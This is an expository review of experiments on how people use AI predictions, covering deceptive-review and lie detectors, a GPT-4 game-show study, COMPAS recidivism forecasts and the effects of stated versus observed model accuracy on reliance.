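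If people follow the model equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, each extra percentage point of agreement adds 2a − 1 percentage points to their accuracy, where a is the model's accuracy. For this model, that is 0.74 points. Anything that raises agreement therefore looks like an improvement in judgment, as two of Lai and Tan's manipulations show.

In the first, they varied the stated accuracy and kept the predictions the same. With each prediction, different groups read that the model was about 87, 70, 60 or 50 percent accurate. Only the 87 percent figure was true, whereas all the figures in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment were true. Workers agreed with the model slightly less often as the stated accuracy fell. Those who read "50 percent" still followed the model more often, and were right more often, than workers who read no figure, even though a model with that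 accuracy would provide no information in a yes-or-no task with balanced answers.

When the statement added that 50 percent meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement was about 10 percent lower than with the bare percentage and accuracy about 7 percent lower. Neither then differed significantly from the group without a figure. Lai and Tan relate this to research on numeracy, which has found that people have trouble acting on percentages and do better with frequencies. That is plausible, but even with the clearer wording, workers don't seem to have ignored the predictions entirely. They would then have scored about 51 percent, but their accuracy was closer to the 61.9 percent of the group without a figure. The clearer wording lowered their accuracy because the 50 percent figure was false and the model's actual accuracy had not changed.

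The second manipulation was a heatmap that highlighted as many words as the real one, but randomly chosen words. Workers who saw it agreed with the model 73.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent for the real heatmap. Both rates were significantly higher than with the label alone. The label-only group's accuracy suggests that it agreed with the model about 66 percent of the time. If so, highlighting random words produced more than half of the heatmap's effect on agreement. The real highlights increased agreement further, but without the random heatmap, the whole increase would have been attributed to the explanation.

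### Teaching people the model's patterns

One way to test whether people are learning to judge reviews themselves is to remove the model's predictions. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used the same reviews and a similar linear classifier, which was right on 86.3 percent of the test reviews. Before the main task, some workers read guidelines that summarized published findings. For example, fake reviews tend to dwell on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, while genuine ones say more about the bathroom or the location. Other workers practised on ten reviews and, after each one, saw the answer and the words that had influenced the model.

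After these tutorials, workers judged 20 reviews without help and were right about 60 percent of the time. Every tutorial group did better than the group without training, but the difference was significant for only two of the five. Carefully chosen practice reviews worked no better than random ones. The gain from tutorials is smaller than the gains from showing predictions, but it's better evidence that people's own judgment improved, since they had no prediction to follow. In interviews, participants said they couldn't see why particular words should mark a review as fake. For example, "Chicago" suggests a review is fake because people who have to imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it.

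In a second experiment, trained workers also received help during the task, and accuracy rose to about 70 percent. One form of help highlighted words in green if the model associated them with genuine reviews and in red if it associated them with fake ones. This helped about as much as adding the predicted label. Lai and colleagues see the highlighting as a way to help people while leaving the decision to them. But a linear classifier makes its prediction by adding up word weights, so anyone who compares the amounts of red and green can roughly infer the label. Lai and Tan had used a single colour in the earlier study to avoid this.

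Of the 320 workers who saw coloured highlights, 26 (8.1 percent) outscored the model on the 20 reviews they each judged, compared with 2 of 480 in the experiment without live help. But with only 20 reviews, someone who accepted nine in ten of the model's predictions and overrode the rest at random would beat it about 5 percent of the time.

The third experiment compared the linear classifier with BERT, a neural language model that classified 90.9 percent of the reviews correctly. Workers saw words highlighted by one model or the other, without predicted labels. They did better with the linear classifier's highlights, even though it was the less accurate model.

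### Weaker detectors and the reluctance to accuse

If a detector is right two times in three and people agree with it equally often whether it is right or wrong, raising their agreement rate by one percentage point raises their accuracy by only about a third of a point. People's own habits then matter more, especially truth bias, the tendency to assume that others are honest.

In *How humans impair automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) collected true and false answers people gave about themselves and trained a detector on them. The detector alone was right 69 percent of the time, according to Loconte and colleagues. When people could overrule it, accuracy fell back to chance. When they could only adjust its score, they did no better than the detector alone. By the break-even formula, someone who is right half the time alone should gain from such a detector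 unless she ignores it or switches to its wrong answers more than twice as often as to its right ones. Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest a simpler explanation, truth bias. A person who calls nearly every statement true will be right about half the time, whatever the detector predicts. A model can therefore be far above the break-even accuracy and still not help, because people don't use it.

A larger experiment did find a benefit. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, paid people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a bonus if a later reader believed the lie. A detector built on BERT classified 66.9 percent of the statements correctly. Then 2,040 new participants, 510 in each of four groups, each judged one statement. They knew that half of the statements were lies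 and that an author they accused would lose a bonus.

Without the detector, participants were right 46.5 percent of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance, and called only 19 percent of statements lies. Those who always saw the detector's prediction were right 56.5 percent of the time. They accepted 57 percent of its predictions overall, including 87 percent of its "true" predictions but only 40 percent of its "lie" predictions.

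The same reasoning as for the hotel reviews implies that these participants accepted about 60 percent of the detector's right predictions and 51 percent of its wrong ones. Around half of this gap follows from truth bias, not from an ability to spot the detector's mistakes. The detector was right 73 percent of the time when it predicted "true" and 63 percent when it predicted "lie", so anyone who prefers to believe people will accept more right predictions than wrong ones even without noticing any mistakes. Before treating a difference in acceptance rates as good judgment, a researcher should check for this by calculating the rates separately for each kind of prediction.

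Another group could buy the prediction for five pence, a tenth of the bonus for a correct answer. Only 31 percent bought it. They followed a "lie" prediction 85 percent of the time and were right in 58.1 percent of cases, compared with 47.4 percent for those who didn't buy it. The buyers were probably no better at the task to begin with, because in a fourth group, where participants could ask for the prediction but never received it, those who asked and those who didn't were equally accurate. Because so few people bought the prediction, the group that could buy it was right in only 50.8 percent of cases overall. An experiment that shows everyone the prediction may therefore overstate how accurate people would be with the same model if they had to ask for its prediction.

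Loconte and colleagues varied the detector's accuracy. Their 373 participants each read ten statements about events such as a car accident or an operation, along with scores from an invented AI. One group saw scores that were 89 percent accurate and the other saw scores that were 54 percent accurate, and each group was told its AI's accuracy. Participants answered on the same scale as the AI, from certain lie to certain truth. Performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher truth score than a randomly chosen lie, which is 0.5 at chance. Participants with the accurate AI reached 0.76, while the AI alone reached 0.90. Those with the inaccurate AI reached 0.57, not significantly different from the AI's 0.54. People therefore made the accurate AI's judgments worse, but because the study had no unaided group, it doesn't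 show how much they gained from seeing those judgments.

Most of the disagreement was over accusations of lying. On the 100-point scale, participants' ratings were on average about 17 points closer to the "truth" end than the accurate AI's "lie" scores, but only about 3 points closer to the "lie" end than its "truth" scores. They differed most from the AI's most confident accusations, partly because the participant's slider started in the middle and moderate answers are far from extreme scores. But disagreement grew with the AI's confidence only for accusations, so reluctance to call someone a liar probably contributed.

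### A language model less accurate than its users

None of these detectors was clearly worse than the people it advised, so the studies provide little evidence about harm from bad advice. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested that case with richer material, transcripts of the 1950s American game show *To Tell the Truth*. Three contestants claim to be the same person and answer a panel's questions. The real one must answer truthfully, but the other two may lie. A random guess is right a third of the time.

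The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, an older language model, which was right on 56 percent of 132 transcripts. The team chose five transcripts for each group so that GPT-4's accuracy on them was 20, 40 or 60 percent. The 545 participants first guessed alone, then saw the AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own answer or take the AI's. Half the groups learned how accurate the AI was on their five transcripts.

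| AI's accuracy | Did participants know it? | Accuracy before seeing the AI's guesses | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 46.2% |

Participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched to its answer on 22 to 25 percent of all transcripts, with no significant difference between the three AIs. On average they expected it to be right on about three of the five transcripts, whichever AI they had. The worst AI significantly lowered their accuracy, and the best significantly raised it.

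The middle AI was right 40 percent of the time and the participants 39.8 percent, and the small drop in the participants' accuracy was not significant. The break-even formula predicts this result for people who can't tell right guesses from wrong ones. The AI didn't help, even though it was better than chance, because the participants were also better than chance.

The comparison between the three AIs is imperfect because each judged a different set of only five transcripts. On the transcripts where GPT-4 did worst, people's first guesses were right 27.8 percent of the time across both information conditions, significantly worse than chance, so the same impostors probably fooled both people and GPT-4. The AI's accuracy therefore varied together with the difficulty of the task.

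The effect of disclosure doesn't have this problem, because people who were told the AI's accuracy read the same transcripts as people who weren't. Knowing the accuracy made people less likely to replace their own answer with the AI's. Switching fell from 22 to 14 percent of transcripts for the worst AI and from 24 to 17 percent for the middle one, with no significant difference for the best. Disclosure also prevented the loss from the worst AI. Even so, the participants who still switched to that AI's answer on 14 percent of transcripts knew it had been right on only one in five, which is worse than picking a contestant at random.

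## Choosing a task where people and models perform alike: predicting reoffending

With hotel reviews, people became more accurate simply by following the model more often. But people and the available models are about equally accurate at predicting reoffending, so following the model indiscriminately should barely change a person's accuracy. A clear gain would therefore be evidence that people know when to follow the model. However, the expected effects are small, and most of the experiments can't measure them.

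### Short profiles and a ceiling near 70 percent

Most of these experiments use data that ProPublica, an American news organization, obtained on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. The data include each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal history, whether police arrested the defendant again within two years, and a risk score from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). COMPAS is commercial software that had assessed more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Its scores run from 1 to 10, and researchers usually treat 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant will reoffend. Participants read a few sentences giving a defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal history, then predict whether the defendant will commit another crime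 within two years.

COMPAS is right about roughly 65 percent of these defendants, and individual participants about 62 percent. More information doesn't seem to help much. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, whose 2018 paper *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* started the debate, matched COMPAS's accuracy with a model that used only age and number of previous convictions. Farid argued in Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* that accuracy normally rises with more data, so the fact that it didn't suggests, but doesn't prove, that there is no more signal to find.

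Later work puts the ceiling only slightly higher, at 68 percent for a simple statistical model. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave 1,000 of the same profiles to three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo. On average, these came within two points of COMPAS, although nobody had trained them for the task. The models are now old, but a newer one would have the same few facts to work with. Other risk tools do no better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six tools for pretrial decisions with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

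Part of the limit on accuracy comes from using arrest records to measure reoffending. Some people commit crimes without being arrested, and police arrest some people who have done nothing. These errors are uneven across races, since police arrest black people for drug offences at almost four times the rate for white people, as Dressel and Farid acknowledge. Suppose the arrest records are wrong about one defendant in ten, at random. A forecaster who is right about what 75 percent of defendants actually do would then score only 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 percent. These random errors would also shrink the measured difference in accuracy between two forecasters by a fifth, making people and models look more alike than they are.

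### The dispute over lay judgment

Dressel and Farid recruited 400 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each judged 50 defendants from a sample of 1,000, so every defendant received 20 judgments. After each answer, workers saw whether they were right and their running score. Everyone earned a dollar, and those who finished above 65 percent accuracy earned five more. The average worker was right 62 percent of the time. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) reports that the majority prediction of the 20 workers was right for 67.0 percent of defendants, compared with 65.2 percent for COMPAS. That difference was not significant. A second group of 400, who also saw each defendant's race, did about equally well.

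In September 2018, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues replied sharply to the paper in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. They pointed out that COMPAS had beaten the average worker by a statistically significant margin, so only the crowd of 20 had matched it. They also thought the experiment had made the task too easy. The profiles contained almost only strong predictors, whereas a real case file is full of irrelevant and misleading material. The feedback trained the workers during the experiment, while judges seldom find out what happened to the defendants in their cases.

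Bansak (2019), in *Can non-experts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the same data to see how reliable the predicted probabilities were. Bansak used the share of the 20 workers who predicted reoffending as the crowd's probability, and found it too extreme. Two statistical models were better calibrated. Calibration matters if a court wants a probability, but the share of workers who say yes is not a probability that any of them would state. If 20 workers each think a defendant is 60 percent likely to reoffend, they will all say yes, and the crowd's probability will be 100 percent.

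Bansak also found that individual workers' scores ranged from 38 to 80 percent, and saw this as a reason not to rely on any one person. But luck alone would produce a spread of about that size. If 400 people each had a 62 percent chance of being right on any case, their scores on 50 cases each would range from roughly 41 to 83 percent.

Whether feedback and simple profiles had flattered the workers was something an experiment could settle. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, had 645 Mechanical Turk workers judge 50 defendants each, and chose at random who received feedback. They used four sets of records with different base rates, meaning the share of defendants who reoffend. Two of the sets came from Broward County:

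| | Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Rearrest for a violent crime (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Workers with feedback, last 10 cases | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody reoffends | 52% | 89% |

The result replicated on the original task, where feedback raised accuracy by only two percentage points. People did much worse without feedback only where reoffending was less common, though Holsinger and colleagues had expected this on the original task too. The researchers repeatedly told the workers the base rate. Yet the workers were right only 60 percent of the time when 11 percent of defendants reoffended, so they must have wrongly flagged at least 29 of every 100 defendants, an error psychologists call base rate neglect.

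Predicting that no one will reoffend is as accurate as COMPAS, at 89 percent. In an experiment with such cases, people's accuracy could rise from 60 to 80 percent with the model's help just because a series of low scores led them to predict reoffending less often. To find out whether people can distinguish defendants who will reoffend from those who won't, researchers need a measure of how well people rank defendants by risk, such as the AUC.

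Lin and colleagues used the other two sets of records to test richer profiles. Some workers saw five facts about each defendant, and others saw the same five plus ten more, such as facts about employment and drinking. The extra facts barely changed accuracy. They improved how well the team's statistical model ranked defendants by risk, but not how well people did. In the set with a 9 percent base rate, the half of defendants whom workers with full profiles considered riskiest included 58 percent of those who went on to reoffend, compared with 50 percent for a random half. The model's riskiest half included 80 percent. All the added facts were relevant, so the experiment did not test the effect of the misleading material that Holsinger and colleagues had in mind.

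Biswas, Kolczynska and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of In-Group Bias and Balanced Data*, also left out feedback, and gave each participant a set of defendants balanced by race and by whether they had reoffended. Participants' predictions were less accurate than those in earlier surveys but fairer, in that error rates differed less between black and white defendants. The team credits both changes, but it made them together and compared the results with other researchers' surveys, so the study can't separate their effects. Lin and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence about feedback because it used random assignment.

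The evidence still supports Dressel and Farid's claim that untrained people come within about three percentage points of COMPAS on short profiles with balanced outcomes, with or without feedback. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, found nearly the same human accuracy, 62.4 percent, among 20 people recruited as former jurors. The evidence also supports the critics' claims that people fall well behind when reoffending is rare and that they make poor use of a fuller file. Lawyers still argue about the original numbers, and *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* responds to commentators who cite them as proof that risk instruments are no more accurate than laypeople.

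The base rate and the feedback change people's unaided accuracy and therefore the break-even accuracy. In the violent-crime task, people who switch equally often to right and wrong predictions would break even at a model accuracy of 60 percent without feedback and 83 percent with it.

### Which defendants each side gets wrong

Two forecasters with the same accuracy can still help each other if they fail on different cases. Tan and colleagues compared COMPAS with the combined judgment of Dressel and Farid's 20 workers on each of the 1,000 defendants. The last column below gives the shares one would expect if the two made their errors independently:

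| | Actual share of defendants | Expected share with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.0% | 42.3% |
| Only COMPAS right | 16.2% | 22.9% |
| Only the workers right | 15.9% | 22.6% |
| Both wrong | 18.9% | 12.2% |

The errors overlap because people and COMPAS rely on the same facts, mainly the number of previous offences, followed by age. Both get the easy cases right. On average, the defendants whom both correctly predicted would reoffend had 7.9 previous offences, while those whom both correctly predicted would not reoffend had 0.3 and were ten years older.

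Someone who always knew whether to trust the workers' judgment or COMPAS's would be right on 81 percent of defendants. Tan and colleagues fell far short of that. They trained models to combine the two judgments and tested them on the third of defendants where the workers and COMPAS disagreed. The best combination reached an AUC of 0.60. The same kind of model reached 0.59 with only the profile and the workers' judgment, so COMPAS added almost nothing. The defendants whom only the workers judged correctly looked much like those whom only COMPAS judged correctly, so the profiles gave little indication of which judgment to trust.

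These shares show what the break-even formula predicts when a and h are nearly equal, if the crowd stands in for a single person. Unaided accuracy is 64.9 percent and model accuracy 65.2 percent. People who switch indiscriminately can gain at most 0.3 points, and they gain that much only if they follow COMPAS every time. If they switched to right and wrong predictions at the pooled rates of Berger and colleagues, the gain would be

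0.34 × 16.2 − 0.20 × 15.9 = 2.3 percentage points.

At those rates, the break-even accuracy would be about 58 percent, compared with 52 percent if errors were independent. But the pooled rates come mostly from other tasks, where people may be able to tell from the material that a prediction is wrong. The defendants' profiles give few such clues, so the true gain is probably between zero and two points.

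### What people do with a prediction

*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) came closest to testing this directly. In the study, 103 online participants judged 50 of the Broward County defendants. After each judgment, they saw a yes-or-no prediction from a model that was right on 68 percent of these defendants, and they were told this figure. Participants were right 60.2 percent of the time before seeing the prediction and 61.6 percent afterwards.

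Participants disagreed with the model in 1,458 of 5,150 cases and switched to its answer in 340 of them (23 percent). In another 50 cases, they first agreed with the model but then changed their answer. The model was 7.8 percentage points more accurate than the participants, so switching in a random 23 percent of disagreements should raise their accuracy by 1.8 points. The 50 changes away from the model's answer would lower it by about 0.4 points if they were also random. The expected gain is therefore roughly 1.4 points, which matches the gain in the experiment, so there is no sign that participants knew when to follow the model.

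Grgić-Hlača and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that participants' final answers differed from the model's more often when the model was wrong. But final answers include all the cases in which participants never changed their minds. The effect was also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for differences between the 50 defendants.

The team also concluded that people respond more to a prediction that someone will not reoffend. But their percentages are shares of all cases, including those where the participant already agreed with the model. Participants disagreed with "will not reoffend" 1,149 times and with "will reoffend" only 309 times, so they had many more chances to switch to "will not reoffend". They switched in at most 23 percent of their disagreements with "will not reoffend" and at least 26 percent of their disagreements with "will reoffend".

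Follow-up experiments, with about 20 people in each condition, found no effect of feedback or of paying for correct answers, though experiments that small could easily miss one. People did follow the advice more when they were paid to follow it.

Vaccaro and Waldo (2019) used a one-step design with 225 Mechanical Turk workers and 40 Broward County defendants. Workers who saw only the profile were right 54.2 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for those who also saw the COMPAS score and 65.0 percent for COMPAS itself. A third group saw the score with a warning about possible racial bias, modelled on one that the Wisconsin Supreme Court recommends, and was right 53.5 percent of the time. Neither the score nor the warning made a significant difference.

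In a second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo secretly lowered the scores by up to three points for some workers and raised them by up to three for others. The workers' own risk scores averaged 3.88 when they saw the lowered scores and 5.96 when they saw the raised ones. A displayed score can therefore shift people's risk estimates considerably, even though the real scores had not improved their yes-or-no predictions.

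*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) offers an explanation. In this study, 531 laypeople each judged 40 profiles, this time of offenders in Pennsylvania. Police had rearrested 42 percent of these offenders within three years. Participants estimated the probability of rearrest and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. After seeing the tool's probability, they moved their own estimate towards it but rarely changed their yes-or-no prediction. They also often predicted rearrest for people whose chances they put well below 50 percent. Even with the tool's help, they did worse than the tool on every measure.

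The form of the advice may therefore matter as much as its accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues showed people only a percentage, while Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed a yes or no that people could adopt as their own answer. The way people are asked to answer matters too. Lin and colleagues collected probabilities and counted anything above 50 percent as a yes. If their workers resembled those in the Pennsylvania study, asking directly for a yes or no would have produced even more predictions of rearrest and, in the low base rate sets, probably even lower accuracy.

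Ben Green and Yiling Chen also asked people for probabilities in two experiments published in 2019, so their results are not shares of correct decisions. Fogliato and colleagues summarize this work and that of Vaccaro and Waldo, and conclude that risk scores improved people's predictions slightly or not at all. Green and Chen also found that seeing the score raised people's estimates more for black defendants than for white ones, but the Pennsylvania study did not replicate this.

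### How many decisions it takes

A gain of one or two points is very hard to detect by comparing separate groups. The significance test that Vaccaro and Waldo report implies a standard error of about 2.2 points for the difference in accuracy between workers with and without the score. Their experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about six points or more, even though each group made 3,000 decisions. To detect the 2.3-point gain calculated above, a study would need about 6,500 decisions per group, even if the decisions were all independent. Suppose instead that people are right 62 percent of the time and the model 65 percent, and that people switch to the model's answer in 23 percent of disagreements, regardless of who is right. The expected gain is then 0.7 points, and detecting it would take more than 75,000 decisions per group.

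A two-step design needs far fewer decisions because it compares each final answer with the same person's first answer to the same case. About 1,250 decisions would be enough to detect the 2.3-point gain. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, the standard error of the 1.4-point gain would be about 0.4 points if the changes in answers were independent. The actual error is larger because the same people and defendants recur, but the design still has a large advantage when the person and the model are similarly accurate.

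More participants can't make up for a small number of defendants. A model that is right on 65 percent of all defendants may be right on 52 to 78 percent of a random 50. When people and the model are about equally accurate overall, the random selection of defendants can determine which of them is more accurate in the experiment, and so whether following the model helps. The Pennsylvania study avoided this problem by using 3,523 offenders. An experimenter with only 40 or 50 cases should at least measure the accuracy of both the people and the model on those cases, instead of using their accuracy on the full records.

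### Whether the score works as an anchor

Vaccaro and Waldo interpret the result of their second experiment as anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to the first number people see. But people who treated the score as useful evidence would also give higher ratings when the score was higher, so the result fits both explanations. To separate the two, researchers have to vary whether people see the score before or after forming their own view. If the score is an anchor, it should influence people more when they see it first.

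Experiments that asked people to judge before seeing the tool's score have had conflicting results. In one of Green and Chen's, participants estimated the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be rearrested before trial. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that they did best when they gave an estimate before seeing the score and then revised it. Fogliato and colleagues found almost no difference in performance between people who judged before seeing the score and people who saw it first. Those who judged first ended up closer to the tool's estimates, which is the opposite of what anchoring would produce.

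Agudo and colleagues' own experiments tested judgments of guilt instead of predictions of reoffending. In the first, 150 participants in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and saw assessments from a fictitious AI system, which was wrong about the third. The wrong assessment misled participants more when they saw it before making their own judgment. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's later study also agreed less with the AI when they had to commit to a judgment before seeing its advice.

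One possible reason for the difference is the strength of the evidence. The witness statements pointed clearly to guilt or innocence, and an X-ray can show a trained reader a great deal, so someone who has formed a firm view from them has reason to resist a wrong prediction. A short criminal record leaves people unsure, and the typical participant in the Pennsylvania study spent only ten seconds on each case, so participants were not strongly committed to their first answers.

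### From online participants to judges

Judges have different information from these participants and different decisions to make. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who reviewed research on judicial use of risk tools, divide the information available to a judge into three parts: records that the tool also uses, informative signs missing from those records, such as remorse, and noise, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own fatigue. Lay experiments keep the records and remove most of the rest. A judge's errors may therefore overlap less with the tool's than a layperson's do, which would give the judge and the tool more chances to correct each other. But the noise could also make the judge less accurate than an online worker with a tidy profile.

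A judge's decision also involves more than prediction. Fogliato and colleagues analysed actual sentencing decisions and found that they depended on the gravity of the crime as well as the likelihood of rearrest. Green and Chen (2020) warn in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that better predictions need not lead to better decisions, because a score may make officials give more weight to risk and less to other aims.

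Direct evidence from courts is harder to interpret. Before *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) proposed a method for field experiments, estimates of how scores affect judges came from observational data or hypothetical cases. Outcomes are also systematically missing. If a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended on release, so it is often impossible to tell whether the judge was right to override the tool.

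Officials override risk tools much more often in some settings than in others. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, prison officials in Catalonia disagree with a risk tool called RisCanvi only 3.2 percent of the time, although fewer than one in five of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The officials may not be deferring blindly, since they might have reached many of the same ratings alone. Agudo and colleagues see much less deference in experiments with similar tools, including the one in *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022).

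The research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed comes overwhelmingly from the United States, where judges often override risk tools. They conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The effects on lay participants were also small, but perhaps for different reasons. Online participants had little beyond the profile to weigh against a prediction, while a judge who overrides one may have information the tool lacks or priorities other than preventing rearrest. The review found little evidence on when overrides improve decisions and when they worsen them.

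## Telling people the model's accuracy and letting them see it

An experimenter can influence how accurate people think a model is by changing the accuracy figure in the instructions or the performance they see. Changing the figure takes one sentence and leaves the model's advice the same, but to change its performance, the experimenter must change its predictions, so people react to different advice as well as to a different record. Outside the laboratory, users often have only the figure. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) point out in *Misplaced Trust* that users rarely get prompt feedback on a real system's accuracy.

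### Stating different figures truthfully

The easiest way to vary the stated accuracy is to invent it, as Lai and Tan did in their experiment with hotel reviews. This raises an ethical objection, and participants who notice something unrealistic may also behave differently, which is why Suresh and colleagues used only real models and real figures.

An experimenter can tell one group a model's accuracy and withhold it from another, or word the same figure in two ways, without deceiving anyone. Comparing several accuracy levels honestly requires several models. Yin and colleagues built a rule-based classifier, a support vector machine, a neural network and a random forest, with accuracies from 60 to 95 percent on test data. All four made the same predictions on the forty dates in the experiment, so each group could read a true figure and still receive the same advice.

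The method works only if the models share enough mistakes. To score 80 percent on the forty dates, all four models have to be wrong about the same eight. A model that is 95 percent accurate makes only about 25 mistakes in 500 cases, so there are few to choose from, and even the best model gets them wrong. Participants who read "95%", which was the model's accuracy on the test data, then saw mistakes four times as often as that figure suggested.

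### The stated figure before and after a summary of results

In the first speed-dating experiment, participants who were given an accuracy figure saw it in the instructions and beside every prediction. Over the first twenty dates, before any feedback, those who read 90 or 95 percent generally followed the model more than those who read 60 percent, 70 percent or no figure. There were almost no significant differences within either group, so a figure of 60 or 70 percent had about the same effect as none.

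The differences were modest. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, put the agreement rate at about 75 percent for people who read no figure and about 80 percent for those who read 90 or 95. (The axes of the original charts run from 73 to 89 percent for agreement and from 20 to 60 percent for switching, but the group averages cover only part of those ranges.)

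The stated figure mattered much less after the summary screen, which showed participants their own score and the model's 80 percent:

| Share of variance that stated accuracy explained | First twenty dates | Last twenty dates |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Agreement rate | 3.6% | 0.7% |

Both effects remained statistically significant. But there was no longer a significant difference in agreement rate between any two groups, and only five pairs of groups differed significantly in switch rate. In four of those pairs, one group had read that the model was 60 percent accurate and the other that it was 90 or 95 percent accurate.

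That is a large effect for one screen summarizing twenty cases. A model that is right 90 percent of the time will get 16 or fewer out of twenty random cases right about 13 percent of the time, so a score of 80 percent is only weak evidence against a true accuracy of 90 percent. Yin and colleagues warn that people may lose trust in an accurate model if it happens to get a few early cases wrong.

The experiment also varied the stakes. Everyone earned $1.50, and about half the participants earned another ten cents for each correct final answer, up to $4 in total. The bonus had no significant effect on how often people followed the model, before or after the summary, and did not change the effect of the stated accuracy. This makes it less likely that participants ignored modest accuracy figures just because nothing depended on their answers. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weak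 evidence about how a doctor would act when a mistake could kill someone.

### When the model's record contradicts the figure

In the second experiment, 757 new participants read that the model was either 60 or 90 percent accurate. The model was then right on 55 percent of the dates for some participants and on every date for the others. Before they saw the summary of its score, participants who had read 90 percent switched more often in both groups. After the summary, they still switched more often if the model had been right every time, but the difference was no longer significant if it had been right on 55 percent of the dates.

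The result after the perfect score is stranger. A model that is right 60 percent of the time would get twenty random cases all right about once in 27,000 attempts, yet the stated 60 percent still made people less willing to rely on the model. This may be because they kept seeing the figure beside every prediction.

Yin and colleagues could not directly compare the two halves of their second experiment, which used different dates, so it does not show that a poor record removes the effect of a good stated figure. In their third experiment, where the stated figures were further apart (50 and 90 percent), the figure had a substantial effect even after a score of 55 percent. They suspect that the second experiment missed a small effect because its two figures were too close together.

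The third experiment, with 1,042 participants, was the only one designed to measure the effect of observed accuracy. The model was right on 55, 80 or 100 percent of the first twenty dates, depending on the group. Every group received the same predictions for the last twenty, but people followed the model more if they had seen it do better on the first twenty, whatever accuracy figure they had read. The evidence for this effect was much stronger in the switch rate (p-values below 10⁻⁸) than in the agreement rate (p-values of 0.032 and 0.005).

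Giving every group the same second half does not remove all the differences between them, because before seeing the summary, participants had already read twenty predictions from a model that was often, sometimes or never wrong. Some of the 55 percent group may have lost confidence before they knew the score, because the predictions looked implausible. An extra group that sees the same first half without the summary would separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the summary. Feedback after every case may also work differently from a summary.

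*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that the confidence a model states for a single answer influences what people believe about that answer, but that the model's observed accuracy has a stronger effect on whether they accept it.

### Comparing the model's score with one's own

Yin and colleagues reanalyzed the data from their first two experiments to see how people used the summary. They considered three possible comparisons: the model's score with its stated accuracy, the participant's score with the model's stated accuracy, and the participant's score with the model's score.

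The agreement rate rose in all ten groups of the first experiment. If people had compared the model's score with the stated figure, those who had read 90 or 95 percent should have been disappointed by 80 percent and followed the model less.

To separate the other two comparisons, the researchers looked at 176 participants whose own score was above the model's stated accuracy but below its observed accuracy, such as someone who had read "60%" and scored 70%. These participants followed the model more after the summary, so they apparently compared their own score with its observed accuracy. Among those who had read "60%", the switch rate rose by 15 percentage points without the bonus and 11 points with it.

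This analysis was exploratory, and the first experiment was a weak test of the idea. Only 68 of its 1,994 participants did at least as well as the model, so a general tendency to follow advice more as the task went on would have produced much the same results. The second experiment, where the model sometimes scored only 55 percent, also mostly fitted the explanation. The exception was that people who had read that the model was 90 percent accurate, saw it score 55 percent and did even worse themselves did not follow it significantly more, perhaps because the gap between the stated and observed accuracy discouraged them.

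Comparing the model's accuracy with their own is a sensible rule for people who can't tell its right predictions from its wrong ones, because their break-even accuracy equals their own accuracy. But most people don't know their own accuracy until somebody marks their answers, so Yin and colleagues suggest that people make some predictions themselves before they start using a model.

### Why identical advice cannot reveal a break-even accuracy

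The groups in the first speed-dating experiment received identical advice but were told different accuracy figures, so only the stated figure can explain a difference between them. This makes the experiment a good way to study trust, but it tests only one level of actual model accuracy.

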